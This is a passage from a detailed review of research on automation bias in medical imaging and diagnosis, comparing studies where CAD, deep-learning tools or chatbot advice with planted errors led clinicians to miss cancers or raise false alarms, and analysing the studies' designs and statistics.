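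Povyakalo and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and they drew the dividing lines after seeing where the effects were. Six readers and 15 cancers are also very few. Readers who score highest on one occasion have usually had some luck, so they tend to score lower the next time, with or without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this explains the loss, since ability was only weakly related to sensitivity in their data. Their 2008 lesion-level study had already handled this problem better by calculating ability and difficulty from both sets of readings. It also showed a loss among the best 10% to 20% of readers.

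However, that loss was on areas CAD had marked correctly, so a missing mark can't have caused it. As one explanation, Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the best readers had seen so many false marks that a mark on a doubtful spot made them less suspicious of it. In the 2013 analysis, CAD had missed 11 of the 15 harder cancers, which would fit harm from missing marks. But when Povyakalo and colleagues checked only the cancers CAD had missed, they found no significant effect. The evidence that CAD hindered some good readers on hard cases is much stronger than the evidence for any particular explanation.

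### Deep-learning aids and the threshold for recall

In the British test sets, CAD left only 23% to 41% of the healthy cases free of marks. Deep learning has since reduced these false marks considerably. In a Swedish study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) used Lunit's Insight MMG, which classed 96% of healthy women as negative at a threshold calibrated for ordinary screening. It still missed 118 of 379 cancers, though that count includes any cancer diagnosed within two years of the mammogram, and some of those may not have been visible yet.

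Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had three breast radiologists read mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists followed the Swedish routine, with two separate readings and a consensus discussion of every woman either reader flagged. They first read the whole set without AI. Six weeks later they read it again with AI scores and marks on the screen from the start. Participants in Kunar's laboratory searches had missed more with this arrangement than when they searched before seeing the AI's output. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also had the decisions from the original screening, when other radiologists had read the same mammograms among thousands of normal ones.

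| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had recalled without it and recalled 16 that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23. But they also recalled fewer healthy women, 53 instead of 124. Their ability to discriminate, on the measure Povyakalo and colleagues used, improved from 0.48 to 0.61.

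The radiologists' sensitivity and specificity both moved towards the AI's. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this kind of shift, which changes the balance between missed cancers and false alarms, from over-reliance that only adds errors. The shift may be welcome where readers recall too many women.

The fall in sensitivity is hard to apply to a clinic because the study radiologists started by recalling a third of the healthy women, which no screening programme would accept. With the AI, they recalled fewer of them. Radiologists in ordinary screening start from about 61% sensitivity and 98% specificity, so moving towards the AI's 69% and 96% would mean finding more cancers. The same software could therefore lower sensitivity in the experiment and raise it in practice, even if people responded to it in the same way.

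The readers mostly gave up findings they had been unsure about. Each reader had graded the mammograms from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning definitely malignant, and nearly all the reversals were of findings graded 3. Across both reading positions, readers changed 168 flags to passes and only six passes to flags, a much more lopsided pattern than in the British data. Random inconsistency would have produced more changes from pass to flag.

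Al-Bazzaz and colleagues write that wrong AI information led readers to dismiss subtle signs, such as tissue distortion or a density in only one breast, more often than obvious ones. Their counts only partly support this. Their table combines the two reading positions, and a mammogram with several signs appears in more than one row.

| Sign the reader had noted | Flagged readings with this sign | Flags withdrawn with AI | Withdrawn although the woman had cancer |
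|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion of the tissue | 202 | 46 (23%) | 10 (5%) |
| Asymmetrical density | 166 | 34 (20%) | 4 (2%) |
| Mass | 518 | 73 (14%) | 29 (6%) |
| Calcifications | 215 | 17 (8%) | 12 (6%) |

Readers withdrew flags on distortions and asymmetries most often, but they were usually right to do so. They rarely withdrew flags on calcifications, small deposits of calcium that can signal cancer, but most of those withdrawals were wrong. Masses accounted for the largest number of wrongly withdrawn flags, so a hospital that worried only about subtle signs would overlook the largest group of errors. The lost cancers were mostly small. With AI, the radiologists found 15 fewer invasive cancers of up to 15 millimetres and six fewer larger ones.

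The mean reading time per examination fell from 21 to 13 seconds. Readers may have searched less because the AI had already marked the suspicious areas, or they may have been faster because they were reading the same mammograms a second time.

### Ten readers and 14 AI false negatives

The largest loss so far comes from a University of Nottingham study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026). Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases while a camera tracked their eyes. As in the Swedish study, they read without AI first and six weeks later with software from Lunit. Forty of the cases were cancers, of which the AI had found 26 and missed 14. The other 20 were healthy women, 14 with false marks from the AI and six whom it had correctly cleared.

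On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, despite their long experience. A typical reader found ten of these cancers without AI and five or six with it.

False marks did not lead readers to recall more healthy women. On the 14 cases concerned, their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Taib and colleagues conclude that people can dismiss false marks, and they recommend that manufacturers set thresholds to keep false negatives low. They also see a drawback in longer reading times. Readers took a median of 25 seconds over cases without visible marks and 34 seconds over cases with four or more, as AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports. Marking more mammograms may also make those without marks more reassuring, which was the difficulty with the old CAD.

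The rise in specificity may also mean that readers had become less willing to recall anyone by the second round. They recalled fewer women with missed cancers and fewer healthy women with false marks. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found the same combination with the same company's software and the same order of sessions. A general shift could explain part of the 32-point fall, but it would have to be very large to explain all of it.

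### What the eye tracking can show

The eye-tracking differences were very small, though they have attracted as much attention as the missed cancers. When readers looked at the AI false negatives, they made 0.47 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per second without AI and 0.44 with it, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. The mean fixation also shortened, from 0.56 seconds without AI to 0.54 with it.

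Accounts differ on where these shorter fixations occurred. AuntMinnie reports them for the cancers the AI missed, but the abstract by Taib and colleagues reports them for the healthy cases with false marks. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, agrees with the abstract and quotes the researchers as describing a "more superficial review" of false-positive marks. Going by the researchers' own words, only the lower fixation rate applies to the missed cancers. The mix-up makes the evidence for a reduced search look stronger than it is, because it attributes two changes in gaze to the missed cancers instead of one. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, writes on that basis that "the visual search itself contracted".

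Even the remaining change is weak evidence. Its p-value is 0.03, and with two measures of gaze and four kinds of case there were at least eight possible comparisons, so one such result could easily arise by chance. More importantly, the fixation rate does not show where readers looked. A reader who never looked at the cancer might have the same rate as one who looked straight at it and judged it harmless. Taib and colleagues infer from the lower rate that reduced search effort led to undetected lesions. To support this, they would need to show that readers looked at the missed cancers less often with AI.

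Two editorials accompanied the full paper in the journal *Radiology*. Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, is concerned that radiologists who are used to an AI that works well might not notice if an update to the mammography machine or the software made the AI worse. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases. The Nottingham study can't show how such habits develop, because its readers had little experience with AI. Abbasi and Giess, of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, want researchers to evaluate the radiologist and the software together, and to follow how the combination changes as radiologists gain experience.

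### When a narrower search finds more cancers

Looking at less of the breast does not necessarily harm the patient. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers et al., 2025), the eye-tracking experiment mentioned in the previous section, found that radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI. Their gaze covered 11.1% of the breast without AI and 9.5% with it, but the time they spent looking at the lesions rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). Total reading time stayed about the same. Sensitivity was 81.7% without AI and 87.2% with it, and specificity was 89.0% and 91.1%, though the researchers regarded both pairs as comparable. The improvement was clearer in the area under the curve, which measures how well readers' ratings separate women with cancer from women without it. It rose by about 4% with AI.

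In relative terms, coverage of the breast fell by about a seventh, more than either of the changes in the Nottingham study. So readers did better in the study where gaze changed more. The two results are compatible if AI draws attention to the places it marks, which helps when the cancer is there and may harm when it is somewhere else. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that Gommers and colleagues raised automation bias as a concern. Their averages combine all cancers, so a gain on most of them could hide a loss on the few that the AI missed.

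The previous section's equation shows how large such a hidden loss could be. In the Nottingham set, the AI had missed 14 of 40 cancers, or 35%. If readers' sensitivity for those cancers fell by 32 points and nothing changed for the others, overall sensitivity would fall by about 11 points. If the AI missed only 10% of cancers, the same loss would lower overall sensitivity by about three points, and a gain of less than four points on the cancers it marked would offset that. Readers in the two studies could therefore have reacted to missing marks in the same way.

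### How the choice of cases, readers and order affects the estimates

The three studies that report separately on cancers the aid did not mark found very different losses in detection, partly because those cancers were easier for readers to see in some studies than in others. The last column of the table compares misses without the aid to misses with it. The share it gives is only rough, because the aid can also help readers find some cancers.

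| | Missed without the aid | Missed with the aid | Joint misses to be expected without any influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taplin and colleagues | 63% | 70% | about nine in ten |
| Alberdi and colleagues (2004) | 54% | 79% | about two in three |
| Taib and colleagues | 29% | 61% | about one in two |

An aid can only make readers miss cancers that they would have found without it. Taplin's radiologists missed most of the unmarked masses even without CAD, so it could cause few additional misses. Without the aid, the Nottingham readers found most of the cancers it missed, so a loss of 32 points was possible. None of these figures can be generalized to all AI misses, because each depends on which missed cancers the researchers included.

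Enrichment can raise or lower the estimate. It probably leads readers to find more cancers without AI, through the prevalence effect. In the Swedish data, sensitivity without AI was 81% in the study and 61% in the original screening, although the readers and the available information also differed. In a clinic, radiologists working without AI might find fewer of the cancers it misses, so relying on it would cause fewer additional misses.

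But readers in a clinic also have more reason to trust a negative result. In the Nottingham set, 14 of the 20 negative AI results were wrong, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 in the previous section's screening example. Radiologists in ordinary screening may therefore search unflagged mammograms even less carefully than the ten readers did. The experiment can't show which of these effects is larger.

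The lack of earlier mammograms probably makes AI look more influential than it would be in practice. Radiologists normally compare a mammogram with earlier ones, because a slight distortion is less worrying if it was already there four years ago than if it has just appeared. The study radiologists in Sweden had no earlier images, biopsy records or information about symptoms, so they could not settle many findings, and those were the ones they changed their minds about when they had AI. With earlier mammograms, they might have cleared more healthy women without AI and dismissed fewer cancers with it.

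Both deep-learning studies put the reading with AI second, so anything else that changed in the six weeks between sessions counts as an effect of AI. Readers who remembered some of the cancers would do better in the second session, which would hide part of the harm. Readers who had come to think they were recalling too many women for further tests would miss more cancers and recall fewer healthy women, which is the pattern in both studies. The British CAD study randomised the order for each reader, and its estimates of harm are among the smallest, but this comparison is only suggestive because the software and cases also differed. A control group that read the same cases twice without AI would show how much results change between sessions anyway.

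Small numbers of readers make the estimates uncertain in a way that statistical significance does not show. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues tested their results over hundreds of mammograms, but only three radiologists read them. The radiologists differed a good deal, withdrawing 30% of the findings graded 3 in one reading position and 48% in the other. Another three radiologists might have missed many more cancers or hardly any. In the Nottingham study, the small number of cancers is the greater limitation. All ten readers saw the same 14 AI false negatives, so their agreement makes it more likely that AI affected them on those cancers, but it is weak evidence about how AI would affect readers on a different 14.

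### Evidence from other kinds of image

All these studies concern mammography, and results from other fields are not directly comparable. Elnaeem's review cites a pathology experiment in which a deep-learning assistant improved performance overall but led readers to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. Elnaeem found no experiment that exposed sonographers to deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning. Ultrasound would add a difficulty that mammography does not have, because the sonographer also decides which images to take. If the sonographer stops scanning early, there is no image of the missed disease for anyone to check.

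*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a test of the opposite error, false alarms by the AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery wall, in brain scans from 20 cases. In some cases, the AI had marked a harmless variation of the blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 such readings without AI but in only seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

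Experience seemed to protect readers from false marks on brain scans, and the experienced readers in Nottingham also coped well with false marks on mammograms. But when the AI missed cancers, the same readers missed nearly half of those they would otherwise have found. An expert can examine a marked spot and recognise it as harmless, but has to find a missed cancer without a mark to draw attention to it.

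## Image-reading experiments with planted wrong advice

Many of the cases that real software gets wrong are also hard for people, so a reader's error on one of them may not be due to the software's advice. Researchers can avoid this problem by making up the advice. They attach a wrong result to an image that most radiologists read correctly and count how many then get it wrong. They can also show the same image with correct advice to some readers and wrong advice to others, so that the difficulty of the image can't explain a difference in error rates between the two groups.

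Planting wrong advice exposes readers to far more errors than they would meet at work. In the experiments below, an eighth to half of the cases came with wrong advice, so the results don't show how often such advice misleads clinicians in practice.

### Wrong categories for mammograms

An early benchmark is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. They graded 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System), on which 1 and 2 mean that nothing looks suspicious, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 point to cancer. Each mammogram came with a category from what the radiologists took to be an AI system, although the researchers had chosen the categories themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of correct ratings:

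| Radiologists | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 11 radiologists in the inexperienced group had been reading mammograms for five months on average, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years. Imaging Technology News (2023) quotes Dratsch as surprised that the very experienced group's ratings got worse too.

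Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment did not measure how the same radiologists would have graded them alone. Some of the beginners' 60-point gap in accuracy between correct and wrong advice may therefore reflect help from the correct advice. If they would have been right 60% of the time alone, correct advice raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong advice lowered it by 40. The lack of unaided readings also makes the three groups harder to compare. They did about equally well with correct suggestions, which may have hidden differences in skill that reappeared when the advice was wrong.

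The percentages also combine suggestions that were too high with any that were too low. A rating of 1 instead of 2 changes little for the patient, but a 3 instead of a 4 can mean a check-up some months later instead of a biopsy. Sánchez gives the simulated system and the 12 errors in 40 as reasons not to generalise from the figures. The experiment does establish that a category on the screen can substantially change the judgement of radiologists at every level of experience.

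### Advice from a computer or from a colleague

Radiologists might follow wrong advice because it comes from a computer, or just because it is advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these two explanations. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant saw eight X-rays online, each with a short patient history, a list of findings and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had written all the advice, but some participants read that it came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and the others read that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. The advice was wrong in two of the eight cases, picked at random for each participant.

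The label made no significant difference to the diagnoses. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they believed an AI had produced it, but they followed it just as readily. They also rated wrong advice about a point lower than correct advice, so at least some of them had doubts, but their accuracy was still about 40 percentage points lower with wrong advice. The other physicians' accuracy was about 38 points lower. Because the label made no significant difference, it is doubtful that this drop has much to do with automation as such, at least when someone sees the advice before forming a view. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians normally ask a colleague only after looking at the case themselves.

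Results differed most between correct and wrong advice in two cases where the reader had to look behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, areas that people often neglect anyway.

Gaube and colleagues also grouped the participants by how they responded to the two wrong suggestions each received. About 28% of the radiologists accepted both and another 28% rejected both. Among the other physicians, 42% accepted both and 17% rejected both. Gaube and colleagues call those who accepted both "susceptible", but two cases per person are too few to identify a type of physician. The radiologists accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses overall. If each had decided each case by coin toss, a quarter would have accepted both and a quarter would have rejected both, which is close to what happened. None of the measured traits predicted who was susceptible.

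Their scoring was also lenient, since a participant who rejected the wrong diagnosis counted as correct whatever diagnosis they gave instead. As in the mammogram experiment, nobody read the images without advice.

### Chest X-rays falsely labelled normal or abnormal

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, included that comparison. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, on average almost four months apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI result. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in a corner of the image and the experimenter read it aloud, which must have made it harder to ignore than in a clinic. The researchers had written these results too, labelling four of the cancers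 normal and eight of the healthy patients abnormal.

In one AI session, the radiologists were told that the AI result would be deleted afterwards, and in the others that it would stay in the patient's file. A radiologist who overrules a stored AI result might have to justify this later, perhaps in court. In the last session, a box also outlined the suspicious area whenever the result was "Abnormal".

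| Session | Share of the four mislabelled cancers missed | Share of the eight mislabelled healthy patients sent for CT |
|---|---|---|
| No AI result | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept on file, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The analysis covers five radiologists, because the sixth had realised the cover story was false. The five made 20 readings of the mislabelled cancers in each session, and missed roughly one of the 20 without AI and between four and seven with it. Familiarity with the images can't explain the increase, since it should reduce errors.

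The differences between the three AI sessions are much less certain. Deleting the result significantly reduced false alarms, from 86.0% to 80.5%, but that is a difference of about two readings in 40. It did not significantly reduce missed cancers. The box significantly reduced missed cancers but not false alarms, which is surprising because the four cancers were labeled "Normal" and had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes on other images saved effort and left radiologists more attention for the rest. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading these X-rays for the fourth time, and the improvement was again only two or three readings.

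Bernstein and colleagues expect the effect to be larger in clinical practice, partly because they planted errors on images that radiologists were likely to read correctly, where a wrong result should be less persuasive. That may be true of each image. However, choosing such images also meant that the radiologists would have found almost all of these cancers without AI, so wrong advice could cause them to miss almost any of them. Radiologists would rarely find such a large share of the cancers that real software misses.

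### Studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent researchers have often used a working AI model and selected its mistakes instead of inventing them. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the brain-scan study described in the previous section, used 20 scans from a radiology practice's records that a commercial product had already analysed. Ten of them had at least one false mark. The nine readers first saw five sample cases in which the software was right, and were told to look at its marks before the original images. Each reader assessed half of the scans with AI and half without, then swapped the halves at least four weeks later, so that an effect of session order would not be mistaken for an effect of the AI.

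As the earlier figures showed, false marks made the inexperienced readers far more suspicious but did not sway the very experienced ones. Moderately experienced readers fell in between, rating 60.0% of the falsely marked vessels as unremarkable without AI and 46.7% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The inexperienced readers also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of 30 false marks, compared with nine when they saw the same vessels without AI.

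In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an estimate from an AI model. For half of the images, they had only ten seconds each. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made considerable errors on the rest.

An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA sequencing requires. If a pathologist puts the share too high, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour DNA and miss a mutation. In 38 of the 560 readings with AI (about 7%), an expert who had been right without AI followed its wrong estimate across this threshold. In 29 readings, the AI led an expert to correct a wrong answer. The mean error still fell, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage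 points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. This is possible because a small shift can move an estimate to the wrong side of 25%, while a much larger improvement may not cross the threshold at all.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far the experts moved towards the AI. In its basic form, the measure is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI estimate − first estimate)

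A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. If the true share is 20%, she has also crossed the threshold. On a variant of this measure, the average weight was 0.51, which Rosbach and colleagues describe as moderate anchoring. Averaging the two estimates is sensible if the AI is as accurate as the pathologist and makes different errors, so a weight of one half is not in itself a bias. It is more worrying that the experts still moved towards the AI, though less, when its estimate was poor.

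Harmful changes occurred in 19 of 280 readings both with and without a ten-second countdown. The mean error in those readings was larger with the countdown (27.8 points compared with 19.4), but this could be chance, since there were only 19 readings in each group and the errors varied widely. There is better evidence that people relied on the AI more when short of time, as the average weight they gave its advice rose significantly from 0.48 to 0.54. The countdown also differs from the time pressure of a long list of waiting cases.

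The third study again used mammograms. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 examinations, half of them with cancer. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's suggested categories by one step, which made them wrong but plausible. When the radiologists saw the AI result first, they followed the wrong suggestion in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they saw it after making their own assessment, they changed a correct assessment to match the AI's error in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

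The 61 changes are clearer evidence of influence, because the radiologists had been right in all of those readings, whereas the 65 may include errors they would have made alone. The changes are also evidence against the hope that committing to a judgement first protects it from wrong advice. In a later round, the radiologists saw heatmaps of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and both rates fell to about 17–18%, but they were then reading the mammograms for the third time, which may have contributed to the fall.

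### How 7% and 60 points can describe the same behaviour

The 7% in pathology and the beginners' fall of 60 points on mammograms measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. Rosbach and colleagues divided the harmful changes by all readings with AI, including those in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. Dratsch and colleagues compared mammograms that had a wrong suggestion with mammograms that had a correct one.

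In an invented example, radiologists make 1,000 readings with an AI that is wrong in 100 of them. On those 100, they would have been right 80 times alone but are right only 20 times with the AI. On the other 900, they are right 80% of the time. Dratsch and colleagues' method gives a 60-point fall in accuracy, from 80% to 20%, while the pathology study's method gives a 6% rate of harmful changes, or 60 in 1,000 readings. If the AI were wrong in 300 readings and the radiologists behaved the same way, the fall would still be 60 points, but the rate would triple to 18%.

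The other results can also be expressed as a share of readings. When the AI result was kept on file and no box was shown, the error rate of Bernstein's radiologists was about 30 percentage points higher on four of the 90 X-rays and 35 points higher on eight. These extra errors make up about 4% of all their readings. The 61 overturned judgements in Milan make up about 10% of the readings in which the radiologists assessed the mammogram first. The pathologists' 7% falls between these two figures.

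Harm was possible only in readings where the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold and the expert had been right when working alone. Expressing the pathology result as a share of those readings would require knowing how many there were. If there were 100 among the 560, the experts gave way in 38% of them. The AI may not have caused all 38 changes, because estimates by eye vary from one day to the next.

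*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation in breast imaging, scored residents' BI-RADS categories and their recommended management separately. It counted residents as showing automation bias even if they gave the correct category, so long as they recommended the management that the AI had wrongly suggested. A study that recorded only categories would count those residents as having resisted the error.

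### Missed disease or false alarms

Of these experiments, only the one with chest X-rays planted both kinds of error and had the same people read the images without AI. False "Normal" advice raised missed cancers by 18 to 30 percentage points, and false "Abnormal" advice raised false alarms by a similar 29 to 35 points. But false "Abnormal" advice misled the radiologists much more as a share of the decisions they got right without AI, which were 97% for cancers and only 49% for healthy patients. It overturned a net 60% to 71% of those correct decisions, compared with between a fifth and a third for false "Normal" advice.

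This is the reverse of the Nottingham result, where sensitivity fell by 32 points on the cancers the AI missed and false marks did no measurable harm. One possible reason is that a mark on a mammogram, unlike the word "Abnormal", gives the reader a spot to examine and dismiss, although false alarms were almost as common when a box showed the location. Another is that a radiologist worried about lung cancer in a smoker may consider a needless CT scan a minor harm. In the aneurysm study, two readers said legal risk would make them feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted.

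The choice of images may matter more than either. Bernstein and colleagues planted "Normal" on cancers that were easy to see and "Abnormal" on healthy patients the radiologists already had doubts about. If wrong advice mainly sways people who are unsure, a different selection could have produced the opposite result. But uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, because most of the vessels on the brain scans that readers rated as more suspicious with AI were ones they had confidently called unremarkable without it.

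The remaining studies don't help settle the question. The mammogram results combine errors in both directions, and the wrong advice in Gaube's study often replaced one disease with another. The aneurysm study tested only false marks, yet many of its readers trusted that the software had been tuned for high sensitivity and worried little about what it might miss.

### How far experience protects

All four studies that compared less and more specialised readers found the latter more resistant to wrong advice, but by very different amounts.

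| Response to wrong advice | Least experienced or specialised | Most experienced or specialised |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: correct rating despite a wrong suggestion | 19.8% | 45.5% |
| Gaube and colleagues: wrong diagnosis accepted | 62% (other physicians) | 50% (radiologists) |
| Aneurysm study: vessel rated unremarkable, without and then with a false mark | 63%, then 23% | 63%, then 63% |
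| Milan study: wrong suggestion followed when shown first | 41.7% | 30.0% |

In the two most recent of these studies, each level of experience consisted of only three people (the aneurysm study) or two (Milan), so one unusually cautious radiologist could account for much of a difference. The pathology study had more participants and measured experience on a four-level scale. The weight of advice was about 0.06 lower at each successive level, which made it 0.18 lower for experts with more than 15 years' practice than for those with less than five. A typical weight was about 0.5, so the protection from experience was real but partial.

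Most of this evidence concerns advice that the reader can see and dispute. It doesn't show that experience also helps when the software flags nothing, and long experience did not protect the Nottingham readers in that situation.

Beginners also have more to gain from following the software. In the aneurysm study, their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100% with AI, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though this drop was not statistically significant. The very experienced readers found 94% of the aneurysms without AI. If the beginners had been as skeptical of the software's marks as the experts were, they would have avoided many false alarms, but they might also have dismissed aneurysms that only the software had detected.

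### How the error rate affects the result

None of these experiments varied the share of wrong advice while keeping everything else the same, so its effect on readers can only be inferred. Frequent errors give readers more chances to notice them and become wary, which would lead the experiments to underestimate the harm. But most of the experiments also included measures to maintain trust, such as starting with a run of cases with correct advice or assuring readers that the system performed about as well as an expert.

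Readers respond to whether the AI flags an image, so its overall error rate is also a poor guide to what they experience. In the chest X-ray experiment, the supposed AI was wrong about 12 of 90 patients. It called 49 patients abnormal, of whom eight were normal, and 41 normal, of whom four were abnormal. A radiologist who believed every result would have been right 87% of the time.

The proportions of wrong advice can be quite different in clinical practice. The aneurysm study assumes that 2% of patients have an aneurysm and that the software has a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%. The software would then flag about 180 of 1,000 scans, about 162 of them falsely. About two of the 820 unflagged scans would show an aneurysm. False flags would therefore make up a larger share of all flags than in the chest X-ray experiment, and missed disease would be far rarer among unflagged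 scans.

Radiologists who use such software every day would have good reason to become sceptical of its flags and to relax when there are none. If they adapt this way, experiments with many diseased patients overestimate how easily a false alarm misleads an experienced user and underestimate how easily a missing flag does.

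## Experiments with written cases and language models

Many diagnoses start from a patient's story rather than an image. To study how AI advice affects these diagnoses, researchers mostly use vignettes, which are short written accounts of a patient's symptoms, examination and test results. Clinicians read each vignette, some of them with advice from an AI, and then name a diagnosis or choose a treatment. Everyone judges similar patients, so researchers can vary the advice at random and compare the answers.

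A vignette leaves out much of a doctor's work. Someone else has already questioned and examined the patient and decided which findings to write down. At the bedside, a doctor who accepts a suggested diagnosis too early may never ask the question that would have refuted it. In a vignette the answer is already on the page, so the experiment can't record this failure. Participants also can't go back to the patient or wait a day to see how the illness develops. Gaube and colleagues, who ran their chest X-ray experiment online, write that a web-based tool captures little of the risk in a real decision and can hardly recreate the discussions physicians have about a patient.

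The differences between written cases and clinical work could distort the results in either direction. Participants may be less careful than they are at work because a wrong answer harms nobody, but they also have fewer interruptions and no other patients waiting. Some researchers make the cases more realistic. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, physicians examined a mannequin in a simulated intensive care unit before a "nurse" asked them what to prescribe.

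### Biased predictions and heatmaps

In a 2023 experiment, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. According to The Hospitalist, they saw two cases without AI, then six with AI predictions, then one with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

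The AI gave each disease a score from 0 to 100. In three of the six cases the scores came from a standard model, and in the other three the researchers had deliberately biased the model. According to a copy of the trial's registration on the website Syfrah, one biased model always gave a high score for heart failure to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. Another did the same for pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older, and a third for COPD whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Each participant saw only one of these biases, and the scores for the other two diseases came from the standard model.

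Working alone, the clinicians made 73.0% of these judgements correctly. Standard predictions raised their accuracy to 75.9%, and biased predictions lowered it to 61.7%. The 11.3-point fall is an average over three diseases, but the model was biased about only one. If the whole loss came from that disease, accuracy for it dropped by about 34 points.

Half of the participants also saw a heatmap on the X-ray. The researchers expected the heatmaps to expose the biased models. For example, the heatmap for the model that overdiagnosed pneumonia in old people highlighted low bone density, not the lungs, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Participants who saw heatmaps were 63.9% accurate with biased predictions, only 2.3 percentage points higher than those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence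 interval −2.7 to 7.2).

Perhaps many participants didn't know what to look for. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds didn't know that AI could be biased by patients' demographics. It also quotes an editorial in which Rohan Khera and colleagues expect time pressure to make such errors worse. This fits the previous section's finding that pathologists gave slightly more weight to AI estimates during a countdown.

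All three biased models indicated disease where there might be none, and the clinicians lost accuracy mainly in specificity. The experiment therefore concerns false alarms and provides little evidence about patients whose disease the AI scores too low. Heatmaps would not have helped with those patients, because the software displayed one only when a score exceeded 50. Later experiments, such as *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, have studied explanations in words instead of heatmaps.

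### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

Language models explain their advice, and faulty explanations can still persuade. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a study in which a model's explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they were shown, although the explanations contained nontrivial errors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual reference works. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers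 planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

Three physicians graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

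These averages include the three vignettes for which both groups received the same advice. If the planted errors did not lower scores on those three, they lowered the overall score on the other three by about 28 points, roughly twice the average loss. Scores also varied more in the group with planted errors, as expected if some physicians followed the wrong advice and others rejected it.

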